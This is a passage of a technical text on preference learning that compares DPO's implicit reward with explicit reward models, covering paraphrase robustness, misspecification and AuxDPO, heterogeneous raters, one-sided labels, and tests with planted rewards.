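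The implicit labels added only 1 point, against almost 4 for the explicit ones. Lin and colleagues kept using the implicit reward of the first DPO policy, with no length correction. Implicit labels gave larger gains in the bootstrapping experiments, which recomputed the reward from the latest policy and penalised length. The result therefore supports using an explicit model in this procedure, but it doesn't show the largest gain that implicit labels can give.

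### Why an update depends on the exact tokens

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for this gap. They argue that an implicit reward depends more heavily on the particular words in a response, while an explicit reward depends more on the network's representation of the whole response.

A language model's network produces a hidden representation, a vector that summarises the text so far. An explicit reward model multiplies the vector $h_{x,y}$ for the prompt and complete response by a trained vector $u$ to get the reward, $\langle u, h_{x,y}\rangle$. A language model instead predicts the next token. It multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix $U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, to get a score for each token, then converts the scores to probabilities.

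To keep the mathematics manageable, suppose that training changes only $u$ or $U$ and leaves the rest of the network fixed. Take one training pair with chosen response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$. A step with learning rate $\eta$ adds $\eta g\,(h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-})$ to $u$, where $g$ is the same weight as in the DPO gradient. The explicit reward of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ therefore changes by

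$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}}(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}\big\rangle.$$

This formula depends on the tokens of $\bar y$ only through their hidden representation. If the network represents "certainly" much as it represents "yes", training on "yes" also raises the reward of "certainly".

The implicit reward behaves differently, most clearly when each response is a single token. Suppose the model is trained to prefer "yes" to "no". The loss depends on the difference between the scores of those two tokens, so each training step moves the "yes" and "no" rows of $U$ in opposite directions. The rows for "certainly" and "nope" don't change. Their probabilities change because all the probabilities must sum to one, but both change by the same factor, so the implicit reward margin between them stays exactly zero however long training continues.

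With longer responses, every position in the new response interacts with every position in the training pair. Let $p$ be the model's next-token distribution just before token $\bar y_k$ of the new response, and $q$ its distribution just before token $v_l$ of a training response $v$. The interaction has the coefficient

$$\rho_{k,l}(v) = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = v_l] - q(\bar y_k) - p(v_l) + \sum_t p(t)\,q(t),$$

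where the first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Each coefficient multiplies the inner product of the two hidden representations at those positions. Up to terms of order $\eta^2$, the change in implicit reward is $\eta g\beta^2$ times the sum of these products for the chosen response, minus the sum for the rejected one.

Suppose both distributions give "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.3 and "maybe" 0.2, so that the last term is 0.38. If the chosen response and the new one both continue with "yes", the coefficient is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.38 = 0.38. If the chosen response continues with "yes" and the new one with "certainly", it is −0.3 − 0.5 + 0.38 = −0.42. When the two hidden representations are similar, the step therefore raises the reward for "yes" and lowers it for "certainly". This happens because the two words are alternatives for the same position. The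 signs reverse for the rejected response, so lowering the reward for "no" can raise it for "nope".

For single-token responses, Razin and colleagues turn this into a theorem. It assumes that:

- the hidden representations stay fixed;
- every training response is one token long;
- both kinds of reward are able to rank the whole training set correctly;
- the reference is the policy's starting point, and the learning rate is below $2B^{-2}\min(\beta^{-2},1)$, where $B$ is the length of the longest hidden representation in the training set;
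- the test responses are single tokens that never appear in the training set.

Under these conditions, both models reach perfect training accuracy, but the implicit reward's accuracy on the test responses is 50 per cent at every step, with half credit for ties. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly at least the pairs that $u^*$ ranks correctly, where $u^*$ is the shortest vector that separates every chosen training response from its rejected partner by a margin of at least 1. The explicit model is therefore not guaranteed to succeed if the hidden representations are badly organised for the task.

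The theorem concerns new responses rather than new prompts. Razin and colleagues cite a result by Im and Li showing that, under similar conditions, an implicit reward can generalise well to new prompts when the responses are the ones used in training. Testing on new prompts with stock responses such as "yes" and "no" could therefore miss the problem.

### The agree-or-disagree test

Real training also changes the network, and real responses have many tokens. To test whether the effect still occurs under these conditions, Razin and colleagues took prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, and wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree. The chosen responses included "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones included "My judgement: never". They trained explicit and implicit reward models on 80 prompts, starting from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion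 parameters and updating all the weights. For the test, they wrote new responses with the same meanings, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

Both kinds of reward ranked the original responses perfectly, including on 40 new prompts. On the reworded responses, the explicit reward models still scored 100 per cent, but the implicit rewards scored 2.2 per cent on the training prompts and 1.9 per cent on the new ones. Other learning rates and betas from 0.005 to 0.1 gave similar results.

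A score of 2 per cent is stranger than 50 per cent, because the implicit reward separated the new responses almost perfectly but put them in the wrong order. The single-token theorem doesn't predict this, since under the theorem the margin stays at zero. Competition between words in longer responses can produce such a score by lowering "certainly" while raising "yes".

Before training, the networks already contained the information needed to rank the responses correctly. When Razin and colleagues computed $u^*$ from the untrained models' hidden representations, it ranked all the reworded pairs correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97 per cent of them for the others.

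The test is deliberately simple. Agreement always ranks higher, whatever the statement, and each side has only two reworded responses, so the 40 test prompts repeat the same four pairs. The result shows that a complete reversal can happen in several models, but not how often one happens in ordinary preference data.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

In a second set of experiments, on realistic data, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, starting from six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the rewards on 200 held-out pairs and on three copies of those pairs in which GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish, which they call token-level shifts. For domain shifts, they used mathematics and code. They then repeated the experiment with 1,000 training pairs from RewardMATH,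 a set of correct and incorrect mathematics solutions, and used RewardBench's mathematics pairs as the token-level shift and chat and code as the domain shift.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | In distribution | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| | Token-level shift | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| | Domain shift | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| RewardMATH | In distribution | 0.971 | 0.972 |
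| | Token-level shift | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| | Domain shift | 0.505 | 0.517 |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust to token-level shifts. The UltraFeedback results support this only in the sense that the implicit rewards are less accurate than the explicit models after the shift. On the paraphrases alone, accuracy fell by about the same amount for both, from 0.752 to 0.687 for the explicit models and from 0.646 to 0.579 for the implicit rewards. Under translation, the gap between them shrank to 3 points in French and 5 in Spanish.

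Most of the difference was already present on the ordinary test set, before any responses were reworded. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the test responses, which express familiar kinds of content in wording that the training set doesn't contain. That fits their theory, but the UltraFeedback results don't rule out other explanations, such as the size of the training set. Lin and colleagues found only a small in-distribution gap on UltraFeedback when they trained on about 100,000 examples. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) reports that explicit reward learning outperformed DPO's implicit reward on two tasks as the number of samples fell, and proves that the two methods differ in sample efficiency under its own assumptions.

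The mathematics results are much clearer. Explicit and implicit rewards both scored 97 per cent in distribution, but on RewardBench's mathematics pairs the explicit models scored 99 per cent and the implicit rewards scored close to chance. The solutions in those pairs come from a different dataset, so more than the wording may have changed. Implicit rewards trained on UltraFeedback scored 73.7 per cent on the same pairs, so what they learned from general chat carried over better than what the mathematics-trained rewards learned about right and wrong solutions.

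Under the domain shift from chat, the implicit rewards had the advantage instead. They scored 0.737 against 0.513 on RewardBench mathematics and 0.830 against 0.754 on code, and tied on RewardMATH. They also did better on code after training on mathematics, by 0.740 to 0.604. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. A plausible reason for the result on RewardBench's near-identical code pairs is that sensitivity to exact tokens helps to find the bug, which may barely change a summary of the whole program.

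They also used Llama 3.1 8B to rule out two simpler causes of the gap. The first was that an implicit reward uses hidden representations from every position, while an explicit one normally uses only the last. An explicit model that averaged over all positions still behaved like the ordinary one. The second was the reference model, but training an implicit reward without one made little difference.

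A third design also supports the explanation. A language model is given the prompt and response and asked whether the answer is correct, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "Yes". This reward is also a token probability, but the token is the same whatever words the response contains. Trained on UltraFeedback, the model scored 0.714 in distribution and 0.666 under token-level shifts, close to the explicit models.

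Explicit reward models are also sensitive to wording. *reWordBench* (2025) changes reward models' inputs in ways that preserve either the meaning or the correct ranking. Some of these changes lowered the accuracy of leading reward models to well below chance. A drop in accuracy on paraphrases therefore does not by itself indicate a defect specific to DPO.

### Ranking answers the model cannot produce

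Another common explanation for the weakness of implicit rewards is that they seem harder to learn when producing correct answers is harder than recognising them, as it often is in mathematics. To give a correct answer a higher implicit reward, training has to make the policy more likely to produce it, whereas an explicit reward model only has to recognise it.

Razin and colleagues show that this reasoning confuses a relative increase with an absolute one. A tiny probability can grow many times over relative to the reference and remain tiny. They prove that an implicit reward can place every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one, even if the policy's total probability of answering correctly satisfies

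$$\pi(\text{correct} \mid x) \le e^{\delta/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct} \mid x).$$

Suppose the reference model answers correctly once in a trillion attempts, beta is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 1. The factor is then $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so a policy that ranks every pair correctly may still succeed only about twice in 100 million attempts. A smaller $\delta$ requires less improvement, because any lead is enough for a correct ranking.

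They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. A proposed route is easy to check by confirming that each step follows an edge, but there is no fast general method for finding one unless P = NP. Each prompt described a graph with ten vertices, and each pair of responses gave one ordering of the vertices that forms such a cycle and one that doesn't. They trained both kinds of reward from Pythia 1B on 1,000 graphs and tested them on 200 more.

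The implicit reward ranked 99.3 per cent of the test pairs correctly, and the explicit reward ranked 98.0 per cent correctly. Yet when Razin and colleagues sampled one response from the policy for each of the 1,200 training and test graphs, none was a correct cycle. The policy's true success rate was therefore probably below 0.25 per cent. A random ordering would trace any given cycle about once in 181,000 attempts, so the policy may not have learned to produce cycles.

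The ranking task may have been easier than an exact check. If the rejected orderings were random, about six of their ten steps would have followed edges that don't exist, and a rough count would have been enough to spot them. But the original explanation still fails, because the implicit reward distinguished right answers from wrong ones even though the model hadn't learned to write the right ones.

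Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generation could help explain why DPO sometimes produces worse policies than reinforcement learning, but their result concerns only the accuracy of the ranking. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports that during ordinary training on HH-RLHF, the policy's accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising as it moved further from its reference, while its win rate against the reference peaked and then fell. Rising held-out accuracy is therefore not a reason to keep training.

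### Benchmarks that disagree

DPO models scored higher than explicit reward models on *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with subtle errors. GPT-4o wrote both responses to most of the prompts, so that a scorer couldn't succeed by detecting which one came from a stronger model. In one example, the correct response states that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A different team varied DPO's reference model.

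The comparison used 13-billion-parameter models from the Tulu 2.5 series, with a DPO model and a classifier (an explicit reward model) trained on each of four datasets. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

| Training data | Classifier | DPO, with reference | DPO, without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
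| Chatbot Arena | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 |

The DPO reward was more accurate than the classifier on all four, by 2 to 5 points. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the reference model, because accuracy fell below the classifier's without it. But the reference-free score is only a likelihood, so the drop doesn't explain why the complete reward beats a classifier. Sensitivity to exact tokens may be part of the reason here too, at least for pairs that differ by one decisive word.

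RM-Bench also tests the effect of style. Each response comes in three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The correct response has the more elaborate style in "easy" comparisons, the same style as the wrong response in "normal" ones, and the plainer style in "hard" ones. A scorer unaffected by style would do equally well on all three. Tulu 2 DPO 13B scored 86.9, 66.7 and 37.7 per cent respectively, while SOLAR 10.7B Instruct scored 57.5, 67.6 and 69.4. The two DPO models are almost equally accurate when style is held constant, but Tulu strongly favours elaborate responses and SOLAR mildly favours plain ones. SOLAR's bias towards plain responses is consistent with its large loss of confidence when the Reward Auditor added Markdown.

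RMGAP reports the opposite result for DPO rewards. For each task in this benchmark, Zhou and Li generated four responses in different styles and wrote prompts that each make one of the four the best choice. A request for a definition of armed robbery, for example, might come from someone preparing legal documents or from someone planning a talk for teenagers. The explicit Tulu 3 8B reward model ranked 62.7 per cent of pairs correctly and picked the best of four responses 39.3 per cent of the time. The DPO model with the same backbone scored 55.4 and 31.1 per cent.

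Those DPO scores are only slightly above what a scorer would get by ignoring the stated preference. Each response is the right answer to only one of the four prompts, so any fixed order of the responses gets exactly half the pairs right and puts the best response first a quarter of the time. The DPO reward evidently depends little on whether a response's style matches the request.

Zhou and Li also worded each prompt in three ways and counted how often all three wordings produced the same ranking of the four responses. The DPO model ranked the responses consistently in 58.8 per cent of cases, close to the best explicit model's 60.4 per cent. A scorer that always preferred one style would be perfectly consistent, so this figure means little without the model's accuracy. It also doesn't contradict the results on paraphrases, because Zhou and Li reworded only the prompts.

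RM-Bench tests whether the scorer notices small errors, and RMGAP tests whether it adapts to what the user asked for. RM-Bench compares the two kinds of model with matched training data, whereas RMGAP matches only their backbone. Neither benchmark isolates the effect of rewording a response, which requires a separate test.

### How to build a paraphrase test

The test starts with held-out pairs of responses whose ranking is known. Each response then needs a paraphrase that keeps its meaning and reuses as few of its words as possible. Razin and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one response at a time and told it to minimise the overlap while keeping all the key information and nuance. Paraphrasing each response separately prevents the rewriter from seeing which is better and making the difference more obvious.

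Paraphrasing or translating the responses doesn't work for every prompt. Razin and colleagues removed prompts that mentioned translation, because translating the responses could have made them nonsensical. Prompts that ask for exact wording, a particular format or a single name should be removed too. If the known ranking comes from a rule such as "Answer without the letter u", a paraphrase can easily break the rule and reverse the correct order.

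The next step is to confirm that the paraphrased responses keep their original order. Razin and colleagues read 40 paraphrases and found 39 valid. The exception was a response to a prompt with only one right answer, such as the name of a country. They then had GPT-5 mini check all 400 responses, and it flagged 9 as possibly invalid. Even if those 9 affected 9 different pairs out of the 200, they could explain a drop in accuracy of at most 4.5 percentage points, but accuracy fell by more than 6 points for both kinds of reward.

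Embedding similarity, which compares vector summaries of two texts, is a weaker check. Zhou and Li required a similarity of at least 0.70 between their original and reworded prompts. A response that replaces "superposition" with "entanglement" could easily pass that threshold. If the known ranking came from a program or verifier, rerunning it on the paraphrases is safer.

Both the policy and the reference model must score the paraphrased responses, since the reference's log-probabilities for the original wording no longer apply. Scoring every combination of original and paraphrased responses, as in RM-Bench's style comparisons, is also useful. The accuracies below are made up.

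| | Original rejected response | Paraphrased rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Original chosen response | 72% | 85% |
| Paraphrased chosen response | 41% | 66% |

Rewording both responses lowers this policy's accuracy by 6 points. The other two cells show that paraphrasing lowers the reward of both good and bad responses, perhaps because the rewriter's style is unlike the training data. Paraphrasing only the chosen responses gives an accuracy of 41 per cent, which could be mistaken for a reversal of the ranking.

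Measuring a drop of 6 points reliably also requires enough pairs. Suppose that, out of 1,000 independent pairs, 120 go from right to wrong after paraphrasing and 60 go from wrong to right. The 95 per cent interval for the drop is about 3.4 to 8.6 points. With 200 pairs and the same proportions, the interval is about 0.2 to 11.8 points, which barely excludes zero.

The same test should be run on an explicit reward model trained on the same preference pairs. If its ranking accuracy drops as much as the implicit reward's, the cause is more likely to be the data or the paraphrases than the use of probability ratios. Grouping the paraphrased pairs by how many words they share with their originals would also help show whether a reward depends on particular tokens, since such a reward should rank pairs less accurately as the overlap falls.

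If the policy fails, training it on paraphrases may help. *reWordBench* reports that explicit reward models trained to give paraphrases similar scores also became more robust to other kinds of change. A DPO policy trained this way should be tested on paraphrases from a different rewriter, because it could otherwise pass by having learned only the first rewriter's vocabulary.

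## Finding why clean preferences can still produce a wrong order

A policy can misrank the responses in its own training pairs, even with consistent annotators, unlimited labels and perfect optimisation. The derivation of DPO assumes the policy can be any distribution over responses. But a real language model has a fixed number of weights, and changing one weight changes the probabilities of many responses at once, so the model cannot represent some combinations of implicit rewards.

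### The closest reward the model can express

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does when the true reward is out of reach. Let $n(x,y,y')$ be the number of times the data compare responses $y$ and $y'$ to prompt $x$. Let $p^*$ be the chance that annotators prefer $y$, and $p_r$ the chance that a reward $r$ predicts under the Bradley–Terry model. Their Proposition 1 states that DPO picks, from the set $\mathcal{R}$ of implicit rewards the policy can express,

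$$\hat r_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{x,y,y'} n(x,y,y')\; d\big(p^* \,\|\, p_r\big), \qquad d(p \,\|\, q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The result follows because the expected loss on a pair is this divergence plus a term that depends only on the annotators. If the policy can express the true reward, that reward makes every divergence zero, and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, DPO trades errors on some pairs against errors on others, giving more weight to pairs with higher counts.

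In their example, a prompt has three responses, labeled fair, good and poor here, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $t$ and gives the three responses probabilities proportional to $e^t$, $e^{-t}$ and 1. The reference policy has $t = 0$, so up to a constant the implicit rewards are $\beta t$, $-\beta t$ and 0. The poor response's implicit reward is therefore always halfway between the other two. In the true order the fair response is in the middle, so no value of $t$ ranks all three pairs correctly. A negative $t$ ranks two pairs correctly, and a positive $t$ ranks one.

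The counts determine which of these DPO selects. In each row below, the two pairs other than fair versus poor have equal counts.

| Share comparing fair with poor | Implicit rewards (fair, good, poor) | Implicit order | Accuracy weighted by training pairs | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.91, −0.91, 0 | fair, poor, good | 98% | 1 of 3 |
| 83% | 0.40, −0.40, 0 | fair, poor, good | 83% | 1 of 3 |
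| 33% | −0.43, 0.43, 0 | good, poor, fair | 67% | 2 of 3 |

In the top row, fitting nearly all the data requires a gap of 1 between fair and poor. Raising $t$ produces most of that gap but lowers the good response by the same amount. The reversal begins once fair–poor comparisons exceed about 65 per cent of the data. The lower two rows match simulations by Gopalan and colleagues, in which the policy's average true reward fell from 1 to 0.90 with the unbalanced counts and rose from 1 to 1.17 with the balanced ones.

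A random held-out split would hide the problem because it has the same mix of pairs as the training set. In the 98 per cent case, the policy would agree with 72.0 per cent of individual annotators' labels, compared with 73.3 per cent for a perfect ranker. With 1,000 test pairs, that difference is well within sampling error.

Test pairs should therefore cover comparisons that are rare in training. With four or five responses per prompt, one can score every pair and give each equal weight. Real datasets seldom repeat the same pair, but they often repeat the same kind of pair. For example, a dataset may have many comparisons between a detailed answer and a thin one, but few between a correct answer and an incorrect one of the same length. Reporting accuracy separately for each kind shows whether high accuracy on a common kind is hiding low accuracy on a rare one.

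It is less clear how often this happens in large models. A language model with billions of trainable weights can often fit nearly all of its training pairs, so it rarely has to get some wrong to fit others. The limit should matter most when developers freeze most of the weights or train only a small adapter. Gopalan and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose as they trained a larger share of the transformer blocks, with little gain above 75 per cent. This fits their explanation, though training more weights could help for other reasons.

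### AuxDPO

Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds a trainable offset $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each training response, so that the loss can fit the preferences without forcing the policy to do all the work. The offsets must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] = 0,$$

where the gradient is taken at the reference model's weights. Adding such offsets to a reward would not change the direction in which reinforcement learning first moves the policy. In the example, AuxDPO gives the policy implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 for fair, good and poor. Offsets of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 bring the totals to the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0.

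With the unbalanced counts, the AuxDPO policy reached an average reward of 1.20. Its probabilities of 0.19, 0.51 and 0.30 still put poor above fair, although Gopalan and colleagues write that it keeps the correct order. Any policy in this class that favours the good response must put poor above fair. A ranking check on an AuxDPO model can therefore find errors that the method was not meant to remove. The offsets don't help with new responses either, because they exist only for the training set.

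After training on UltraFeedback with AuxDPO, the language model Llama 3.1 8B answered 39.3 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options. It scored 27.1 per cent with DPO and 25.4 per cent before either kind of training. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro, AuxDPO scored 52.0 per cent and DPO 46.6 per cent. AuxDPO also beat DPO in all twelve comparisons of how well three models ranked chosen and rejected responses. Those comparisons ranked responses by likelihood, so they don't show that the implicit reward ranked them any better.

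The theory may not explain these gains. There are 8 billion trainable weights and far fewer responses, so the gradients in the condition above are probably linearly independent. If so, only offsets of zero satisfy the condition exactly on the training data. The implementation replaces the condition with a penalty on each batch and adds a term that keeps the offsets away from zero.

### When a separate reward model does better

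Limited capacity can also harm two-stage training, which fits an explicit reward model and then runs reinforcement learning. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* compares two-stage training with DPO by average true reward minus the divergence penalty, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy express the optimum? | Better method |
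|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal, and both optimal |
| Yes | No | Two-stage training, or equal |
| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
| No | No | Either; equal if both can express the same rewards |

One example covers both middle rows. Two responses are equally good, a third is poor, and a limited model always scores the poor one at the average of the other two. Such a model can't score one good response above the poor one without scoring the other below it, so the best fit to the preferences is a three-way tie. If the policy has this limit, DPO leaves it at the reference, while two-stage training learns the true rewards and, at a small beta, moves nearly all the probability to one of the good responses. If the reward model has the limit instead, it gives every response the same score, so reinforcement learning changes nothing, while DPO finds the optimum.

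A better policy need not have a better implicit ranking. When the policy is limited, the two-stage policy's implicit reward places the poor response between the two good ones, so it orders one of the two unequal pairs correctly and scores 50 per cent. DPO's implicit reward ties all three responses, which also scores 50 per cent when a tie counts as half correct.

Small experiments with GPT-2 Large, using a harmlessness scorer as the true reward, followed the same pattern. Freezing the first half of the policy's blocks favoured two-stage training over online DPO, a version of DPO that compares fresh samples as it trains. Training only the reward model's last block and output layer favoured online DPO.

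The explicit model can also have an advantage when data is limited and the true reward is simple. Suppose the reward for the first of two tokens depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ pairs, an explicit model restricted to $k$ features can reach an error of order $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. DPO doesn't benefit from the simple reward because its score for the first token also includes the value of what may follow. However, the lower bound for DPO holds only when $n$ is at least roughly $d^2$. At that size, the error bound for a computationally practical version of the explicit model, $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, is no better than $d/n$.

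### Raters who want different things

A more flexible model doesn't help if the labels come from people with different rewards. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example with two equally common types of rater, each following the Bradley–Terry model.

| Response | Reward for type 1 | Reward for type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| L | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| M | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

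With the two types pooled, raters prefer K to L 49.8 per cent of the time, L to M 52.0 per cent and K to M 57.5 per cent. If a single Bradley–Terry reward explained all three figures, the log odds of K over L and of L over M would add up to those of K over M. They add up to 0.07, but the log odds of K over M are 0.30, so no single reward fits.

With unlimited data and a fully flexible policy, DPO then orders the responses by Borda count, the chance that a response beats an alternative drawn at random from the dataset. This is because each response's predicted win rate equals its observed one at the best fit, and a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate. The order therefore depends on the mix of alternatives in the dataset. If K and L are equally common and M's share rises from 2 to 4 per cent, DPO switches from ranking L above K to ranking K above L, because K beats M more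 often than L does, even though L has the higher average reward throughout.

The same dependence appears with rewards estimated from real opinions. Changing the mix of alternatives could alter the Borda order for 306 of 1,519 Pew survey questions.

Whether such an order counts as wrong depends on how the known ranking combines people's preferences. In another example, one type of rater strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but they beat each alternative 50.3 per cent of the time, so DPO ranks them first. A majority vote of enough raters would also rank them first. This case also passes the log-odds test, since a single reward fits the pooled votes even though it isn't the average of the raters' rewards.

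Anonymous labels don't determine the average reward, because an even split may mean that everyone is indifferent or that two camps have opposite preferences of very different strengths. If the data link two labels from the same person, one can estimate how much raters disagree and partly correct the DPO loss. If every type labels every pair, one can train only on the pairs where all types agree. For Bradley–Terry raters, the log odds of all preferring $y_2$ versus all preferring $y_1$ equal the sum of their reward differences, which is the average difference times the number of types. This method discards every disagreement, and the paper proves that with more than three types, no direct loss of this kind can use the disagreements and still be guaranteed to find the right policy. The alternative is to fit a reward model to each type and average the models' scores.

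In a test with Llama 3 8B, three simulated types of rater preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. DPO's implicit reward agreed with the average reward on 67.4 per cent of test pairs, and an explicit reward model agreed on 89.6 per cent. Training on unanimous labels raised these figures to 71.7 and 93.9 per cent. Both models learned from the same mix of raters, and the gap between them stayed at about 22 points when the labels were unanimous, so the mix explains little of the gap.

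### Labels that all point one way

Most preference datasets record a single label for each pair, which makes every preference look unanimous. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyse the case where each response has its own parameter and appears in only one pair. They prove that every chosen response's lead over its rejected partner then grows towards infinity, whatever the value of beta. A larger beta can only slow the growth.

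In the earlier example, A, B, C and D have true rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Suppose the data contain two correct labels, one for D over C and one for B over A. The loss reaches its minimum when A and C have zero probability and B and D have any probability above zero. C's implicit reward then falls towards minus infinity while B's can stay finite, so B ranks above C by an unlimited margin even though C is better. Training accuracy is still 100 per cent. The loss also does not determine the order of B and D.

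Fisch and colleagues also study likelihood displacement in a model that scores a response only by its word counts. They show that the lost probability moves towards a string that repeats whichever word is most overrepresented in the chosen response.

Fisch and colleagues make nearly the opposite assumptions from Gopalan and colleagues, who study the case of unlimited labels and too few parameters. Fisch and colleagues argue that ordinary training is close to their own case, because policies have billions of parameters and most pairs have only one or a few labels.

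Their remedy is to train an explicit reward model $r$ first and then fit the implicit reward margin to its score difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_1,y_2)}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)+\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)^2\Big].$$

This gives every pair a finite target. A flexible reward model is trained on the same one-sided labels, so its scores could also keep growing, but early stopping or regularisation can limit them before the policy learns from them. IPO also sets a finite target, but it is the same for every pair. If the data contain only the labels that D beats C and C beats B, IPO puts D two units above B. Adding the correct label that D beats B shrinks that gap to 1.33 units.

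Fisch and colleagues tested distillation on summaries of Reddit posts, treating a reward model's scores as the true reward and varying how often the training data preferred the longer summary. When the longer summary was preferred half the time or less, the distilled policies scored significantly higher on true reward than DPO or IPO. On a helpfulness dataset with no added bias, the best distilled policy beat the starting model 65.8 per cent of the time, against 64.2 per cent for DPO. These experiments support distillation as a defence against biased data, but they measure the quality of generated text and don't test whether the implicit ranking improved.

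### Telling the causes apart

A good first check is accuracy on the training pairs, split by kind of comparison. A policy that can't express the right reward keeps getting some kinds wrong however long it trains, while a flexible policy trained on one-sided labels moves towards a perfect score. Several causes can be present at once, so fixing one may remove only part of the error.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test that separates it from the others |
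|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is high on the training mix but low when every kind of pair counts equally | The policy can't express the right reward | Train more of the weights on the same pairs. The order should improve, which it wouldn't with mixed raters |
| The order changes with the mix of comparisons, even in a flexible explicit reward model | Raters want different things | Fit a separate model to each group of raters. Each should match its own group's ranking |
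| Every training pair is in the right order, but the margins keep growing | One-sided labels | Collect several votes per pair and train on all of them. Margins should settle where voters disagree |
| The order is right for the original wording but wrong for paraphrases | Dependence on particular tokens | Score the paraphrases with an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs. It should do better |
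| The implicit reward is right but likelihood is wrong | The reference model's initial preference | Train again with a smaller beta. Likelihood accuracy should rise much more than implicit-reward accuracy |
| Models trained on different data fail on the same test pairs | Wrong labels in the known ranking | Have experts relabel those pairs without seeing the models' scores. Many labels should change |

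## Testing the method on models with a planted reward

When an implicit reward disagrees with a known ranking, either the model learned something else or the method measured the model's reward incorrectly. Experimenters can distinguish between these explanations by choosing a reward, training a model on it and checking whether the method recovers it.

### What each step rules out

| Step | What it rules out |
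|---|---|
| Choose a reward, such as a formula, a program or a fixed scoring model | The known ranking is wrong |
| Train it into a model, then sample from the model to confirm that the average reward rose | The model never learned the reward, so there was nothing to recover |
| Recover a reward without using the chosen one | The two match only because someone fitted one to the other |
| Compare the two rewards on new responses | The match covers only the training responses |
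| Train a fresh model on the recovered reward and compare its behaviour with that of a model trained on the chosen one | The two rewards agree on ordinary responses but not on those that optimisation seeks out |

The design also needs a control. Running the same recovery method on a model trained on a different reward should not return the planted reward. If it does, the match comes from the base model or the recovery method.

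In the third step, it is easy to use the chosen reward by accident. That reward may be used to label the policy's training pairs, but the recovery should use only the policy, the reference model and their outputs. If someone first sorts those outputs with the chosen reward, the recovered reward can match the chosen one even when the policy learned nothing.

Razin and colleagues' agree-or-disagree test, described earlier, follows the first four steps. The implicit reward reversed the planted order when the wording changed, so the result can depend on which test responses are chosen.

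The last step catches errors that a rank correlation can miss. Suppose the four-response example has a fifth response, E, with a reference probability of 0.001 and a true reward of 0, and the recovered reward is correct for A to D but is 20 for E. E is so rare in samples from the reference model that it hardly affects a rank correlation computed on them. Reinforcement learning is much more likely to find E. At a beta of 2, the optimal policy for the recovered reward gives E 92 per cent of the probability, and the average true reward falls from 1 to 0.12.

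For an implicit reward, however, retraining can be circular. Putting the log-ratio into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Training a fresh copy of the reference model on the implicit reward, at the same beta, therefore reproduces the policy that supplied the reward, whatever that policy had learned. Matching behaviour would show only that the reinforcement learning worked. Starting from a different base model makes the test informative, because the new model will write responses that the original policy rarely produced.

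### The sentiment experiment in the DPO paper

In their first experiment, Rafailov and colleagues planted a reward by using an existing sentiment classifier as the true reward. The task was to continue the opening words of film reviews with positive sentiment. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on reviews and drew four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. They then used the classifier to pick the more positive continuation in each of the six possible pairs per opening.

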